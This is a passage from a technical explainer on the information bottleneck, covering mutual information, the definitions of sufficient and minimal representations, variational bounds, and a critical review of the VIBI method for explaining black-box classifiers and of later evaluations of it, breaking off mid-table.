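# Information bottleneck methods for explaining models: VIBI, multi-view variants, and what minimal and sufficient mean

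## What is the information bottleneck, and what do "sufficient" and "minimal" mean in it?

The information bottleneck compresses data by keeping what helps to predict a chosen quantity, the target, and discarding the rest. It comes from *The information bottleneck method* (1999) by Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, who wanted information theory to cover relevance as well as transmission. The classical theory of lossy compression requires a measure, chosen in advance, of how bad each error is, and nobody knows the right measure for a signal like speech. The information bottleneck requires a target instead. For a speech recording, the target could be the transcript if the purpose is speech recognition, or the speaker's identity if the purpose is to recognise the speaker, and these two targets lead to quite different compressed versions of the same recording.

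Among later methods, VIBI (variational information bottleneck for interpretation) applies the information bottleneck to a trained model's input to show which parts account for a decision. Multi-view methods apply it to paired observations, such as a photograph and its caption, to learn compact codes for later tasks. Ideally, both produce a representation that is "sufficient" and "minimal". These terms have exact definitions based on mutual information, which differ slightly from their everyday meanings.

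### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a random quantity X that takes the value x with probability p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x).

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2 and in nats when they are natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin with two heads has none. Shwartz-Ziv (2022), in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, gives the usual intuition that entropy is roughly the smallest number of yes-or-no questions needed to determine the value of X.

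The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Y is known. Mutual information is the difference that knowing Y makes:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Mutual information is symmetric, so X reduces uncertainty about Y by as much as Y reduces uncertainty about X. It is zero only when X and Y are independent, and unlike correlation, it captures nonlinear relationships. Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z), measures how much Y reduces uncertainty about X when Z is already known. It is zero when Y adds no information about X beyond what Z provides.

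One more tool comes up constantly. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions over the same values:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log (p(x)/q(x)).

The KL divergence is zero when p and q agree and positive otherwise. Mutual information is the KL divergence from the true joint distribution of X and Y to the one they would have if independent.

### The objective

Write X for the input, Y for the target and Z for the representation. An encoder turns each input x into a value of Z according to a distribution p(z|x), which may include some randomness. The bottleneck looks for the encoder that maximises

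I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z).

The first term rewards prediction and the second charges for everything Z retains about the input. The weight β sets the price, so a larger β means more is discarded. (Tishby and colleagues wrote it the other way round, minimising I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y), and many papers still do. There a larger β means that less is discarded, which is an easy way to misread a results table.)

The encoder produces Z from X without access to the label Y, so p(z|x,y) = p(z|x). Without this assumption the problem would be pointless, because Z could copy Y even if X contained no information about it. With the assumption, processing X cannot add information about Y, a standard result called the data processing inequality. So I(Z;Y) cannot exceed I(X;Y) or I(X;Z).

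Rodríguez Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2019) point out in *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian* that this second limit also restricts the useful values of β to those between 0 and 1. When β is 1 or more, the objective cannot exceed zero, and a Z that is the same for every input already reaches zero. When β is 0, the objective does not penalize the information Z keeps about the input, so no Z does better than an exact copy of the input.

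### Sufficient, then minimal

A representation is sufficient for the target when

I(X;Y|Z) = 0.

Z is sufficient for Y when the original input adds no information about Y once Z is known, meaning I(X;Y|Z) = 0. Because Z depends on X alone, I(X;Y) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Y|Z), so this definition is equivalent to I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). When Z is a fixed function of X, Tavakoli and Bose (2026), in *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?*, call the missing information, I(X;Y|Z), the "sufficiency deficit". They ask what happens if one freezes that function and does all further compression on its output. Nothing is lost at any β if the deficit is zero, and the loss stays bounded if the deficit is small, though the bound is loose. For a two-valued label, a deficit of 0.01 nats guarantees only that the objective is within about 0.26 nats of its optimum.

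Sufficiency alone is easy to achieve, because the input itself is sufficient for every target. *When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025) describes how this can mislead an experimenter testing whether a neural network represents probabilities internally. The experimenter trains a module to combine two sensory cues, then grafts it into a larger network that has a third cue. A "copycat" module that merely forwards its inputs can perform as well as one that passes on a proper probabilistic summary, so good performance does not establish that the module computes such a summary.

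Hence the second requirement. Federici, Dutta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck*, split what Z retains about the input into two parts:

I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z) + I(X;Z|Y).

The first part is predictive information. The second is superfluous information, which is the information about the input that remains in Z once the target is known. The predictive part equals I(X;Y) for every sufficient representation, so sufficient representations differ in total information only through the superfluous part. A minimal representation is a sufficient one with the smallest possible superfluous part.

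*Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (2026) warns that researchers often conflate sufficiency, which means keeping enough information for prediction, with minimality, which means keeping only what prediction needs. It adds that sufficiency depends on how one scores predictions. If only the best guess matters, a representation can merge an image that is 60% likely to be a cat with one that is 90% likely and still be sufficient. Under the mutual-information definition, it must keep the two images separate because they imply different probabilities for the label.

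### An image made of three bits

Suppose an image consists of three independent fair bits: a shape s, a background b and noise n. The label Y is the shape s, so only one of the input's three bits of entropy is relevant to the label.

| Z | I(X;Z) | I(Y;Z) | Superfluous | Sufficient? | Minimal? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (s, b, n) | 3 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits | yes | no |
| (s, b) | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | yes | no |
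| s | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | yes | yes |
| b | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | no | no |

The last row is as short as the one above it but useless. Only a sufficient representation can be minimal, so b is not minimal, however little it contains.

Other representations are as minimal as s. Its opposite, 1 − s, carries the same information, and so does a picture a thousand pixels wide that is all black for one shape and all white for the other. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, stress that a minimal representation need not have few dimensions, and that any reversible recoding of one is just as minimal. They also connect minimality with nuisances, their term for variables that affect the input but are independent of the target, like b and n. A sufficient Z holds at most I(X;Z) − I(X;Y) of information about any nuisance, so if this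 difference is zero, Z holds none. For Z = (s, b) the limit is one bit, which is the background.

The objective scores the four rows at 1 − 3β, 1 − 2β, 1 − β and −β. For every β strictly between 0 and 1, s scores highest, so changing β within this range doesn't change the solution. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, proved that whenever the label is a function of the input, copying the label is likewise optimal for all β from 0 to 1, with ties at the two ends. They believe this condition holds in many if not most real classification problems.

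If Z shows the shape with probability α and a blank otherwise, it holds α bits about the input and the same α bits about the label, so every α ties at a score of zero when β = 1. Each such Z is also the best possible at its level of compression, although it only blanks out the answer at random. Kolchinsky and colleagues conclude that being optimal in the bottleneck sense does not make a compression interesting. To reach the intermediate levels at all, they replace the compression term with its square. In the three-bit example with β = 1, the squared version gives α = ½.

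When the target is noisy, the optimum is generally not sufficient. For example, if X and Y are jointly Gaussian numbers with correlation 0.5, they share about 0.21 bits of information. Tavakoli and Bose restate the exact solution for Gaussian data, in which the best Z is a scaled copy of X plus independent noise. At β = 0.1, this Z contains 0.79 bits about X but only 0.13 of the available 0.21 bits about Y, so about 0.66 of its bits are superfluous. The useful and superfluous parts sit in the same number, so they can't be separated the way they were in the three-bit example. Once β reaches 0.25, the square of the correlation, the best Z is pure noise. In general, as Achille and Soatto state, the objective gives a representation that is both minimal and sufficient only in the limit as β goes to zero.

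This looseness is partly deliberate. Statisticians had long defined a minimal sufficient statistic as a sufficient summary computable from any other sufficient summary, but useful exact statistics of this kind exist only for special families of distributions. As Shwartz-Ziv explains, the bottleneck relaxes that idea by letting the summary be random and capture only part of the predictive information.

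### Why mutual information is hard to compute

Calculating mutual information from its definition requires the probability of every combination of values. One can list all eight inputs made of three bits, but there are too many possible photographs to list. Exact calculation is practical when all the variables are discrete with manageable numbers of values, or when they are all jointly Gaussian, but rarely otherwise.

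Mutual information is hard to estimate from samples when the variables have many dimensions. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) argue that if each coordinate spans a range A and the probability density has features as small as a, an accurate estimate needs far more than (A/a)^K samples, where K is the total number of dimensions. Even with A/a = 2, a 28-by-28-pixel image would need more than 2^784 samples. They report that traditional estimators often fail beyond about ten dimensions. But when the dependence between the two variables runs through a few hidden factors, the number of factors determines how many samples are needed. They obtained reliable estimates for such synthetic data with 500 dimensions from as few as 256 samples.

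*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves a limit on any method that computes a lower bound on mutual information from N samples and is right at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. Such a method will almost never report more than 2 ln N + 5 nats. For 60,000 samples, that is about 27 nats, or 39 bits, even if the true value is in the hundreds. Getting a larger bound requires assuming something about the distribution or giving up the guarantee.

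Newer estimators have not resolved this. In *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) compared three broad classes of estimator and found that each performed best in some cases. They judged raw pixels from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, too hard to work with directly, so they ran their tests on features from a trained network.

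I(X;Z) can be meaningless in an ordinary neural network. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, explain that a network without internal randomness typically preserves every distinction between inputs in tiny variations of its activations. I(X;Z) is then either infinite or equal to the entropy of the input, whatever the network has learned. This is one reason bottleneck methods add noise to Z.

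### Two bounds that a network can optimise

*Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) avoids this problem by optimising a lower bound on the objective. The bound replaces two intractable distributions with ones that are easy to compute.

For the prediction term, start from I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z). The encoder has no influence on H(Y), so only H(Y|Z) matters, and this is the average of −log p(y|z). Computing the true p(y|z) would require a sum over all possible inputs. Alemi and colleagues put a second network in its place, a decoder q(y|z) that guesses the target from Z. Using the wrong distribution can only raise the average:

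average of −log q(y|z) = H(Y|Z) + average of KL(p(y|z)‖q(y|z)).

The KL term is never negative, so

I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) − average of −log q(y|z).

The average on the right is the cross-entropy loss, the ordinary prediction loss for training classifiers. Lowering it raises a guaranteed floor under I(Z;Y).

The compression term works the same way in the other direction. I(X;Z) equals the average over inputs of KL(p(z|x)‖p(z)), which measures how far the code for one input stands out from the codes for inputs in general. The troublesome part is p(z), the mixture of the codes for all inputs. Put a fixed reference distribution r(z) in its place, and

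average of KL(p(z|x)‖r(z)) = I(X;Z) + KL(p(z)‖r(z)) ≥ I(X;Z).

This gives a ceiling. Putting floor and ceiling together yields the loss to minimise:

average of −log q(y|z) + β × average of KL(p(z|x)‖r(z)).

The designer chooses the form of the encoder, the decoder and the reference, so no step requires estimating an unknown density from samples. In Alemi and colleagues' experiments, the encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each input, Z is drawn from a Gaussian with those parameters, and r(z) is a standard Gaussian. Writing Z as the mean plus the spread times random noise lets gradients pass through the sampling step, so the usual gradient methods still work.

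Both bounds can be loose. Tavakoli and Bose show that the lower bound on I(Z;Y) is exact only when the decoder equals the true p(y|z), and the upper bound on I(X;Z) only when the reference equals the true p(z). In the three-bit example, Z = s is a perfect representation, but if the decoder gives the right label only 90% probability, the lower bound is 0.85 bits instead of 1. If the reference assigns one shape three times the probability of the other, the upper bound is 1.21 bits instead of 1. A low upper bound therefore shows that Z contains little information about the input, but a high one may only reflect a badly matched reference.

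Alemi and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. At β = 0.001 its error rate was 1.13%, compared with 1.38% for the same kind of network without the bottleneck. The best results came when the upper bound on I(X;Z) was between 10 and 100 bits. Identifying one of ten equally common digits takes only 3.3 bits, so either the representation was far from minimal or the bound was far above the true value, and we can't tell which from the bound alone. Around β = 0.01 the error rate rose sharply as I(X;Z) dropped below 3.3 bits. If each image has one correct digit, the result of Kolchinsky and colleagues implies that the exact objective would still keep all the information about the label at that β, so the loss must come from the approximation or the training.

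### Choosing a model's output as the target

So far Y has been the true label. Explaining a black box after training means finding which features of an input account for the model's output, without changing the model. A bottleneck can do this if Y is the model's output instead.

Using the classifier's output as the target instead of the true label changes what the minimal sufficient representation keeps. Suppose a classifier trained on the three-bit images has gone wrong and returns the background. The minimal sufficient representation for the true label is still s, but for the classifier's output it is b, and the shape is superfluous. Someone who wants to find out what the classifier is doing therefore needs b, even though recognising shapes requires s.

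## How does VIBI choose the parts of an input that explain a decision?

VIBI selects a few words or image patches from which another network can predict the black box's output. Bang, Xie and colleagues introduced it in *Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach* (2019). They wanted explanations to be brief and comprehensive, which they measured with the bottleneck's compression and prediction terms, respectively. VIBI needs only the black box's inputs and outputs, so it applies to any kind of model. It doesn't retrain the black box, so the black box loses no accuracy.

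### From chunks to an explanation

The user first divides the input into chunks. A single pixel or letter means little to a person, so Bang and colleagues mostly used larger chunks: words, runs of five words or whole sentences for text, and small square patches for images. A 28-by-28-pixel image cut into 4-by-4-pixel patches has 49 chunks.

The explainer reads the whole input and gives each chunk a probability, with all the probabilities adding up to one. VIBI then draws k chunks according to these probabilities, where k is a number the user fixes in advance. The mask z holds a 1 for each drawn chunk and a 0 for every other chunk. The explanation is

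t = x ⊙ z,

where ⊙ multiplies every number in a chunk by that chunk's mask value. The drawn chunks pass through unchanged and the rest become zero. In text, each word enters the network as a list of numbers, and a word outside the selection becomes a list of zeros.

The approximator receives only t and gives a probability q(y|t) to each possible output y of the black box. The two networks train together to minimise

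average of −log q(y|t) + β × average of KL(p(z|x)‖r(z)).

This loss adapts the one from Alemi and colleagues to masks. The compressed representation, written Z in the previous section, is now t, and lower-case z is the mask. The first term is large when the approximator predicts the black box's output badly from the sampled chunks, so training makes the explainer more likely to select chunks that improve the prediction. The second term, a stand-in for I(x;t), penalizes the explainer for departing from a fixed reference distribution over masks.

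This loss does not use the true label. If the black box classifies a negative film review as positive, the approximator is trained to predict "positive", and the explainer is trained to select words that support that prediction. Bang and colleagues give an example in which the black box misclassified a lukewarm review of a gangster film as positive. VIBI's selection included "enjoyable" and "exciting", which plausibly explain the mistake.

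Neither network has to be simple, because the reader sees only the selected chunks. By contrast, LIME, a popular method, makes many altered copies of one input, runs the black box on them and fits a small linear model to the results. That linear model is the explanation, so it has to stay readable. In the digit experiment below, VIBI's approximator had 32 and 64 filters in its two convolutional layers, against 10 and 20 in the black box. A network of that size may be able to recognise a digit from patches that the black box hardly used, so good predictions by the approximator are weaker evidence about the black box than they appear.

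Fixing k also departs from the bottleneck principle, which would let the amount of retained information vary with the input. Bang, Xie and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in the conference version that selecting chunks deviates from the strict theory, in which the best explanation is the most compressed one, but they accept this because people can read the result. *SMILE* (2026), a bottleneck method for medical diagnosis, instead adds a penalty for each feature it keeps, so the number kept depends partly on the objective.

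### Training through a random choice

Neural networks learn by following gradients, which measure how the loss changes when a parameter changes slightly. A hard choice has no useful gradient because a small change in a word's probability, such as from 0.40 to 0.41, usually leaves the mask the same. Averaging over every possible mask would restore the gradient, but there are 211,876 ways to choose 4 patches out of 49, and about two trillion ways to choose 5 words from a review of 750.

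VIBI avoids both problems with the Gumbel-softmax trick, which replaces a hard choice with a soft one. For each chunk j, it draws a random number u_j between 0 and 1 and converts it into noise:

g_j = −log(−log u_j).

It adds the noise to the log of the chunk's probability and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

c_j = exp((log p_j + g_j)/τ) / Σ_i exp((log p_i + g_i)/τ).

The largest entry of c falls on chunk j with probability exactly p_j, so the noise reproduces the intended random choice. The temperature τ controls how close c is to a single 1 among zeros. Because c varies smoothly with the probabilities, gradients can pass through it to the explainer.

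One soft draw selects one chunk. To select k, VIBI makes k independent soft draws and takes the largest value that each chunk received in any of them:

z*_j = the maximum of c_j over the k draws.

During training, the soft mask z* takes the place of z.

Bang and colleagues illustrate the method with the sentence "I cough a lot at night", a black box that decides whether the speaker has flu, and k = 2. Suppose the explainer gives the six words the probabilities in the table below, and let τ = 0.5. The probabilities and the noise are invented for the example.

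| Word | Probability | Noise, draw 1 | Soft draw 1 | Noise, draw 2 | Soft draw 2 | Soft mask z* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | 0.05 | −0.19 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| cough | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.81 | −0.83 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| a | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| lot | 0.15 | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| at | 0.05 | 1.03 | 0.03 | −0.48 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| night | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 1.03 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

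For "cough" in the first draw, the log of 0.40 is −0.92, and adding the noise of 0.67 gives about −0.25. Dividing by τ = 0.5 and exponentiating gives 0.61. Doing the same for all six words and summing the results gives 0.75, so the share of "cough" is 0.61/0.75, or 0.81. With the same noise, its share would have been 0.54 at τ = 1 and more than 0.99 at τ = 0.1.

The approximator then receives "cough" at 81% strength, "night" at 85%, "lot" at 10% and traces of the other three, so even the words outside the selection contribute a little during training.

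Two draws can also land on the same word, which happens 28% of the time with these probabilities and leaves the mask with one large entry instead of two. VIBI inherited this scheme from L2X ("learning to explain"), which Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Learning to Explain*. They describe it as drawing one feature at a time, k times, and discarding duplicates, which yields at most k features. They chose it because it is easier to relax than drawing k distinct features. Xie and Ermon (2019), in *Reparameterizable Subset Sampling via Continuous Relaxations*, later extended the trick to whole subsets and reported better results on feature selection.

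After training, VIBI drops the noise, ranks the chunks by probability and shows the top k, here "cough" and "night". This takes one pass through the explainer, whereas LIME typically has to run the black box thousands of times for each input. But during training, with the probabilities above, the two draws pick exactly "cough" and "night" only 24% of the time, so the approximator is trained mostly on masks other than the one the user sees.

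### How often the approximator agrees with the black box

Bang and colleagues tested VIBI on two standard tasks. One black box was a recurrent network that classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative with 87% accuracy. The other was a small convolutional network that recognised MNIST handwritten digits with 97% accuracy. They measured fidelity, the share of test inputs on which the approximator's output agrees with the black box's. For each input, they averaged the approximator's predictions over 12 soft masks.

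The VIBI paper compares VIBI with L2X, LIME, SHAP and saliency maps. SHAP divides a prediction among the features according to a rule from game theory. Saliency maps score each feature by how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in that feature. The table gives some of the results as percentages.

| Data | Chunk | k | Saliency | LIME | SHAP | L2X | VIBI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
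| Reviews | sentence | 1 | 38.7 | 72.7 | 49.5 | 87.6 | 87.7 |
| Reviews | word | 5 | 41.9 | 75.6 | 50.1 | 73.8 | 74.4 |
| Reviews | five words | 3 | 41.4 | 67.9 | 49.1 | 83.3 | 83.5 |
| Digits | 2×2 patch | 16 | 91.2 | 77.0 | 94.2 | 93.4 | 94.8 |
| Digits | 4×4 patch | 4 | 86.3 | 60.9 | 94.8 | 95.3 | 94.8 |
| Digits | 4×4 patch | 10 | 94.9 | 70.5 | 95.1 | 96.5 | 96.7 |

A single sentence selected by VIBI was enough to predict the black box's classification of a review nearly 88% of the time. For images of digits, four patches covering about 8% of the image were enough about 95% of the time. VIBI beat saliency, LIME and SHAP in most settings, though LIME did slightly better with five separate words. LIME also did better when the chunks were single pixels. With 64 pixels, it reached 98.2%, compared with 95.9% for VIBI.

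These comparisons are hard to interpret because each method used its own approximator. VIBI and L2X used trained neural networks, LIME and SHAP used a sparse linear model for each input, and saliency used a straight-line extrapolation from the gradient. A low score can mean that the selected chunks were uninformative or that the approximator was too crude to use them. Saliency's scores of 39% to 42% on the reviews suggest that its approximator was too crude, since random guessing between two answers would agree about half the time.

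L2X is the fairer comparison, because its approximator is also a neural network and its training differs from VIBI's mainly in lacking the compression term. In the ten settings that Bang and colleagues highlight, the two methods' fidelity differed by at most 1.4 percentage points, and L2X was ahead in three. So the high fidelity comes from training a selector and a predictor together, which L2X already did, and owes little to the bottleneck's compression. Bang and colleagues also ran a stricter comparison, in which the unselected chunks are exactly zero, and VIBI usually did better than L2X.

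They trained each method three times and reported the best run. Their margins of error, mostly under one percentage point, are about as large as the number of test inputs alone would produce, so they leave out the variation between training runs. If that variation is large, reporting the best of three runs overstates the performance of every method, especially the least stable ones.

### What people could tell from the selected chunks

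For the reviews, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw five words selected from a review and judged whether the review was positive, negative or neutral. Their answers matched the black box's output 44.7% of the time when VIBI selected the words, compared with 35.6% for L2X, 34.2% for saliency and 33.8% for LIME. Bang and colleagues conclude that VIBI explains the black box better than the other methods.

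The black box never outputs "neutral", so a neutral answer always counted as a mismatch. The supplement to the 2019 version reports each type of answer separately, which considerably changes how the results look. The last column is calculated from that breakdown and excludes neutral answers.

| Method | Matched | Opposite | Neutral | Matched, without neutral answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
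| VIBI | 44.7% | 33.1% | 22.3% | 57% |
| L2X | 35.6% | 18.8% | 45.6% | 65% |
| LIME | 33.8% | 17.4% | 48.8% | 66% |
| Saliency | 34.2% | 23.6% | 42.2% | 59% |

People committed to an answer far more often when shown VIBI's words, but those answers were wrong more often than with any other method. Guessing at random between "positive" and "negative" would have matched the black box about 50% of the time, compared with 44.7% for VIBI. Whether VIBI did best therefore depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer, and a wrong answer is usually worse for someone deciding whether to trust a model.

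The sample sizes also differed, with 200 reviews for VIBI and 100 for each of the other methods, and five workers per review. This makes the other methods' averages less certain, but doesn't by itself favour VIBI. The 9.1-point gap between VIBI and L2X would be about 3.4 standard errors if all the answers were independent, which is convincing, but only about 1.5 if the five workers on each review always agreed, which is not. The actual figure is somewhere between the two, because people reading the same five words tend to agree but don't always.

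The test also cannot distinguish words that show what the black box relied on from words that summarise the review well. Bang and colleagues used only reviews that the black box had classified correctly, so matching its label was the same as matching the true label.

For the digits, 16 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course rated highlighted patches from 0 to 5. The ratings covered 100 images per method, with four patches in each image. VIBI averaged 3.526 and saliency 3.448, far ahead of L2X at 1.936 and LIME at 1.369. VIBI and saliency were nearly level, with VIBI scoring higher on six of the ten digits and lower on the other four. The instructions reserved the top mark for patches that concisely caught the key characteristic of the digit, which students can judge by looking at the digit, without knowing how the network works.

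### Deciding which T-cell predictions to trust

Bang and colleagues' third experiment is closer to a practical use. T-cells recognise diseased cells through receptors that bind to short protein fragments called epitopes, and predicting which receptor binds to which epitope could help in designing cancer treatments. One person carries an estimated ten billion different receptors, but databases contain only several thousand known receptor-epitope pairs, so a model trained on them will constantly have to make predictions for receptors that were not in its training data.

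The black box was trained on 5,784 pairs from the VDJdb database, half of them binding, with 21 epitopes. Its recall, the share of binding pairs that it predicted to bind, was 0.79 on this data but fell to 0.40 on 9,328 pairs from another database, IEDB. A user would want to know which of its predictions on new receptors to trust.

VIBI highlighted the amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, that best predicted the model's output for each pair. Bang and colleagues counted two explanations as a match when VIBI highlighted the same amino acids at the same positions in two receptors, one from each database, that bind the same epitope. For example, it highlighted an S and a Y at the same positions in two receptors that bind the epitope GILGFVFTL. The black box gave significantly higher binding scores to IEDB receptors with a match than to those without one. Bang and colleagues therefore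 propose accepting a positive prediction when its explanation matches one from the training database.

The result held overall and for five of the six epitopes that the two databases share, but not for the sixth (p = 0.41). The other 92 epitopes in IEDB don't appear in VDJdb, so the rule doesn't apply to them. A more serious limit is that the IEDB data contained only binding pairs, so a higher score was always better. The experiment couldn't test whether matched explanations also accompany high scores for receptors that don't bind, which is the error a user would most want to catch. Receptors that share highlighted amino acids with a training example may also just resemble the training data. If so, a measure of sequence similarity might sort the predictions equally well, but Bang and colleagues don't report that comparison.

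### Later tests by other groups

Several groups have since used VIBI as a baseline for their own methods. Researchers have an interest in their own method winning, but that applies equally to VIBI's original tests, and the later studies cover some questions that the original tests did not.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Explanation-based Counterfactual Retraining(XCR)*, tested whether VIBI needs the black box. They trained the explainer and approximator on the true labels of the CIFAR-10 photographs and of CIFAR-100, a similar set with more classes, and compared the results with ordinary VIBI. They found no significant difference in the explanations and concluded that imitating the black box is unnecessary.

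The explanations may also be similar because the type of network being explained is about 96% accurate on CIFAR-10, so its outputs nearly match the true labels. In the three-bit example, the two targets required different representations only because the classifier was wrong. The experiment would have been more informative with a black box that makes many mistakes. It does show that when a model is accurate, a sensible-looking VIBI explanation is little evidence about that model in particular, since VIBI can produce a similar one without using the model.

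Liu and colleagues' results also suggest that VIBI's training is unstable. With 32 patches on CIFAR-10, the approximator's accuracy was 73.7% at β = 0.1 and 75.8% at β = 0.001, but only 33.4% at the intermediate value of β = 0.01.

Paissan, Subakan and Ravanelli (2023), in *Posthoc Interpretation via Quantization*, found similar instability. They fed the explanation back into the black box and checked how often its prediction stayed the same. Over three training runs, VIBI averaged 73.9% on MNIST with a spread of 16 points, and 42.4% on pictures of clothing with a spread of 18. It scored 26.4% on Quickdraw, a set of sketches in ten classes. Their metric differs from Bang and colleagues' fidelity, but when results vary this much between runs, reporting the best of three could make a large difference.

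Paissan and colleagues also superimposed pairs of digits and asked 23 people to rate how well each method picked out what the classifier had detected. VIBI scored 1.77 out of 5, while PIQ, the researchers' own method, scored 4.04. PIQ had an advantage because it learns to reproduce complete digits, which are easy for both people and classifiers to recognise. VIBI also had to explain overlapping digits after training only on clean ones, but so did the other methods.

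The most damaging results come from Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-Class Model Interpretation*, which presents their own method, AIM. They too ran the black box itself on the selection, keeping ten words of each text and replacing the rest with zeros. The texts were film reviews, social-media posts labelled as hateful or normal (HateXplain), and news articles on four topics (AG News). The table shows how often the black box gave the same answer as for the full text, averaged over five training runs.

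| Method | Film reviews | HateXplain | AG News |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIM | 99.6% | 93.0% | 97.9% |
| L2X | 84.8% | 75.3% | 90.1% |
| LIME | 79.0% | 80.6% | 86.6% |
| VIBI | 56.8% | 67.3% | 66.6% |

On the film reviews, VIBI's ten words did little better than chance. Removing them from the full review also had little effect, lowering the log-odds of the black box's original answer by 0.09 on average, compared with 2.92 for L2X. If the black box started out 95% confident, a drop of 2.92 would reduce its confidence to about 51%, while a drop of 0.09 would leave it at 94.6%. Nearly a third of VIBI's selections were punctuation or common words such as "the", compared with 13% for L2X. In a review that used the word "worst" four times, L2X picked it three times, while VIBI picked it once, along with "burn", "tape", "the" and several commas.

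The black box never saw mostly blank texts in training, so its answers to them may be erratic, whereas VIBI's approximator was trained on such texts. AIM has an advantage here because its training runs the black box on masked inputs. Neither point explains the gap between VIBI and L2X, because L2X also trains an approximator without running the black box on masked texts, yet it kept the black box's answer 28 percentage points more often than VIBI on the film reviews.

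Vo and colleagues tried 18 combinations of β and temperature on the film reviews, and VIBI stayed between 55.2% and 56.8% in all of them, so poor tuning within the range they tested does not explain its result. But their smallest β was 0.1, and they gave VIBI a different type of approximator from L2X's. Since VIBI without its compression term is essentially L2X, the cause must be the compression term, the approximator or some other implementation detail. A run with β set to zero would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

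## What does VIBI's compression term penalise, and can the selection give the answer away?

Bang and colleagues wanted VIBI's compression term to limit I(x;t), the information that the displayed chunks t carry about the input x. The term VIBI trains on instead limits how much the mask varies from one input to the next. It does little to stop the explainer from encoding the answer in the mask.

### How the bound loses the displayed chunks

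The derivation is in the supplement to the VIBI paper. VIBI computes t from x and the mask z, so t can't carry more information about x than the pair (x, z) does:

I(x;t) ≤ I(x;(x,z)) = I(x;z) + H(x|z).

H(x|z) never exceeds H(x), so Bang and colleagues put H(x) in its place:

I(x;t) ≤ I(x;z) + H(x).

H(x) depends only on the data, so training can ignore it. For I(x;z) they use Alemi and colleagues' ceiling, the average of KL(p(z|x)‖r(z)).

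The pair (x, z) includes x, so I(x;(x,z)) equals H(x). The first line of the derivation therefore gives only I(x;t) ≤ H(x), which is true of any explanation, including one that displays the whole input. The second line loosens this bound by adding I(x;z), which training then penalises. Even if training brings I(x;z) down to zero, the bound guarantees only that the explanation contains no more information than the input.

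For text and digital images, an exact formula shows what is missing. If none of the displayed chunks is itself all zeros, anyone can recover the mask from t, and

I(x;t) = I(x;z) + H(t|z).

VIBI's compression term penalises what the positions of the selected chunks reveal about the input, but not what their contents reveal.

Suppose a mask always displays the shape in the three-bit image from the first section. The mask is the same for every image, so I(x;z) = 0, but t contains one bit about the image. A mask that always displays all three bits also has I(x;z) = 0, though it compresses nothing. VIBI's explanations stay short because k, the number of chunks, is preset, and Vo and colleagues describe both VIBI and L2X as sensitive to the choice of k.

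In practice, the penalty also depends on the reference distribution r(z), for which the paper requires only "proper choices". If r(z) is uniform, the natural neutral option, the penalty for a single draw from d chunks is ln d minus the entropy of the explainer's probabilities, so it measures only how confident the explainer is. A mask that always shows the same one of three chunks has a penalty of ln 3, or 1.10 nats, even though I(x;z) is zero.

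Bang and colleagues illustrate the purpose of the compression term with two explanations of a film review, "great, great" and "great, thought provoking". They expect the term to favour the second, although both are equally short, because the first is redundant. Suppose the review has 100 chunks, counting "thought provoking" as one, and the explainer gives probability ½ to each chunk in the pair. With a uniform reference, the penalty is ln 100 − ln 2 = 3.91 nats per draw for either pair, because the calculation doesn't depend on which words the chunks contain.

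The exact I(x;t) might even favour the wrong pair. Once a reader has seen one "great", a second is less surprising than "thought provoking", so the repeated word probably carries less information about the review. The prediction term does discourage repetition, since a second "great" takes up one of the k places and gives the approximator little new information.

### What changing β did in the experiments

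L2X is VIBI with β = 0, so comparing the two should show what the compression term contributes. Bang and colleagues compare them on "rationale fidelity", fidelity measured with all but the top k chunks set exactly to zero. Their main results use β = 0.1. With four 4-by-4-pixel patches of a digit, VIBI scored 77.5% and L2X 65.0%. With three five-word chunks of a review, VIBI scored 66.0% and L2X 69.4%.

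VIBI led in all six digit settings in the main text, by 3.6 to 19 percentage points, and in three of the four review settings. Bang and colleagues conclude that the compression term can help information flow purely through the explanation. But L2X led in three of the five additional digit settings in the supplement. The supplement also gives the results for other values of β, some of which are below, as percentages.

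| Chunks displayed | L2X (β = 0) | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
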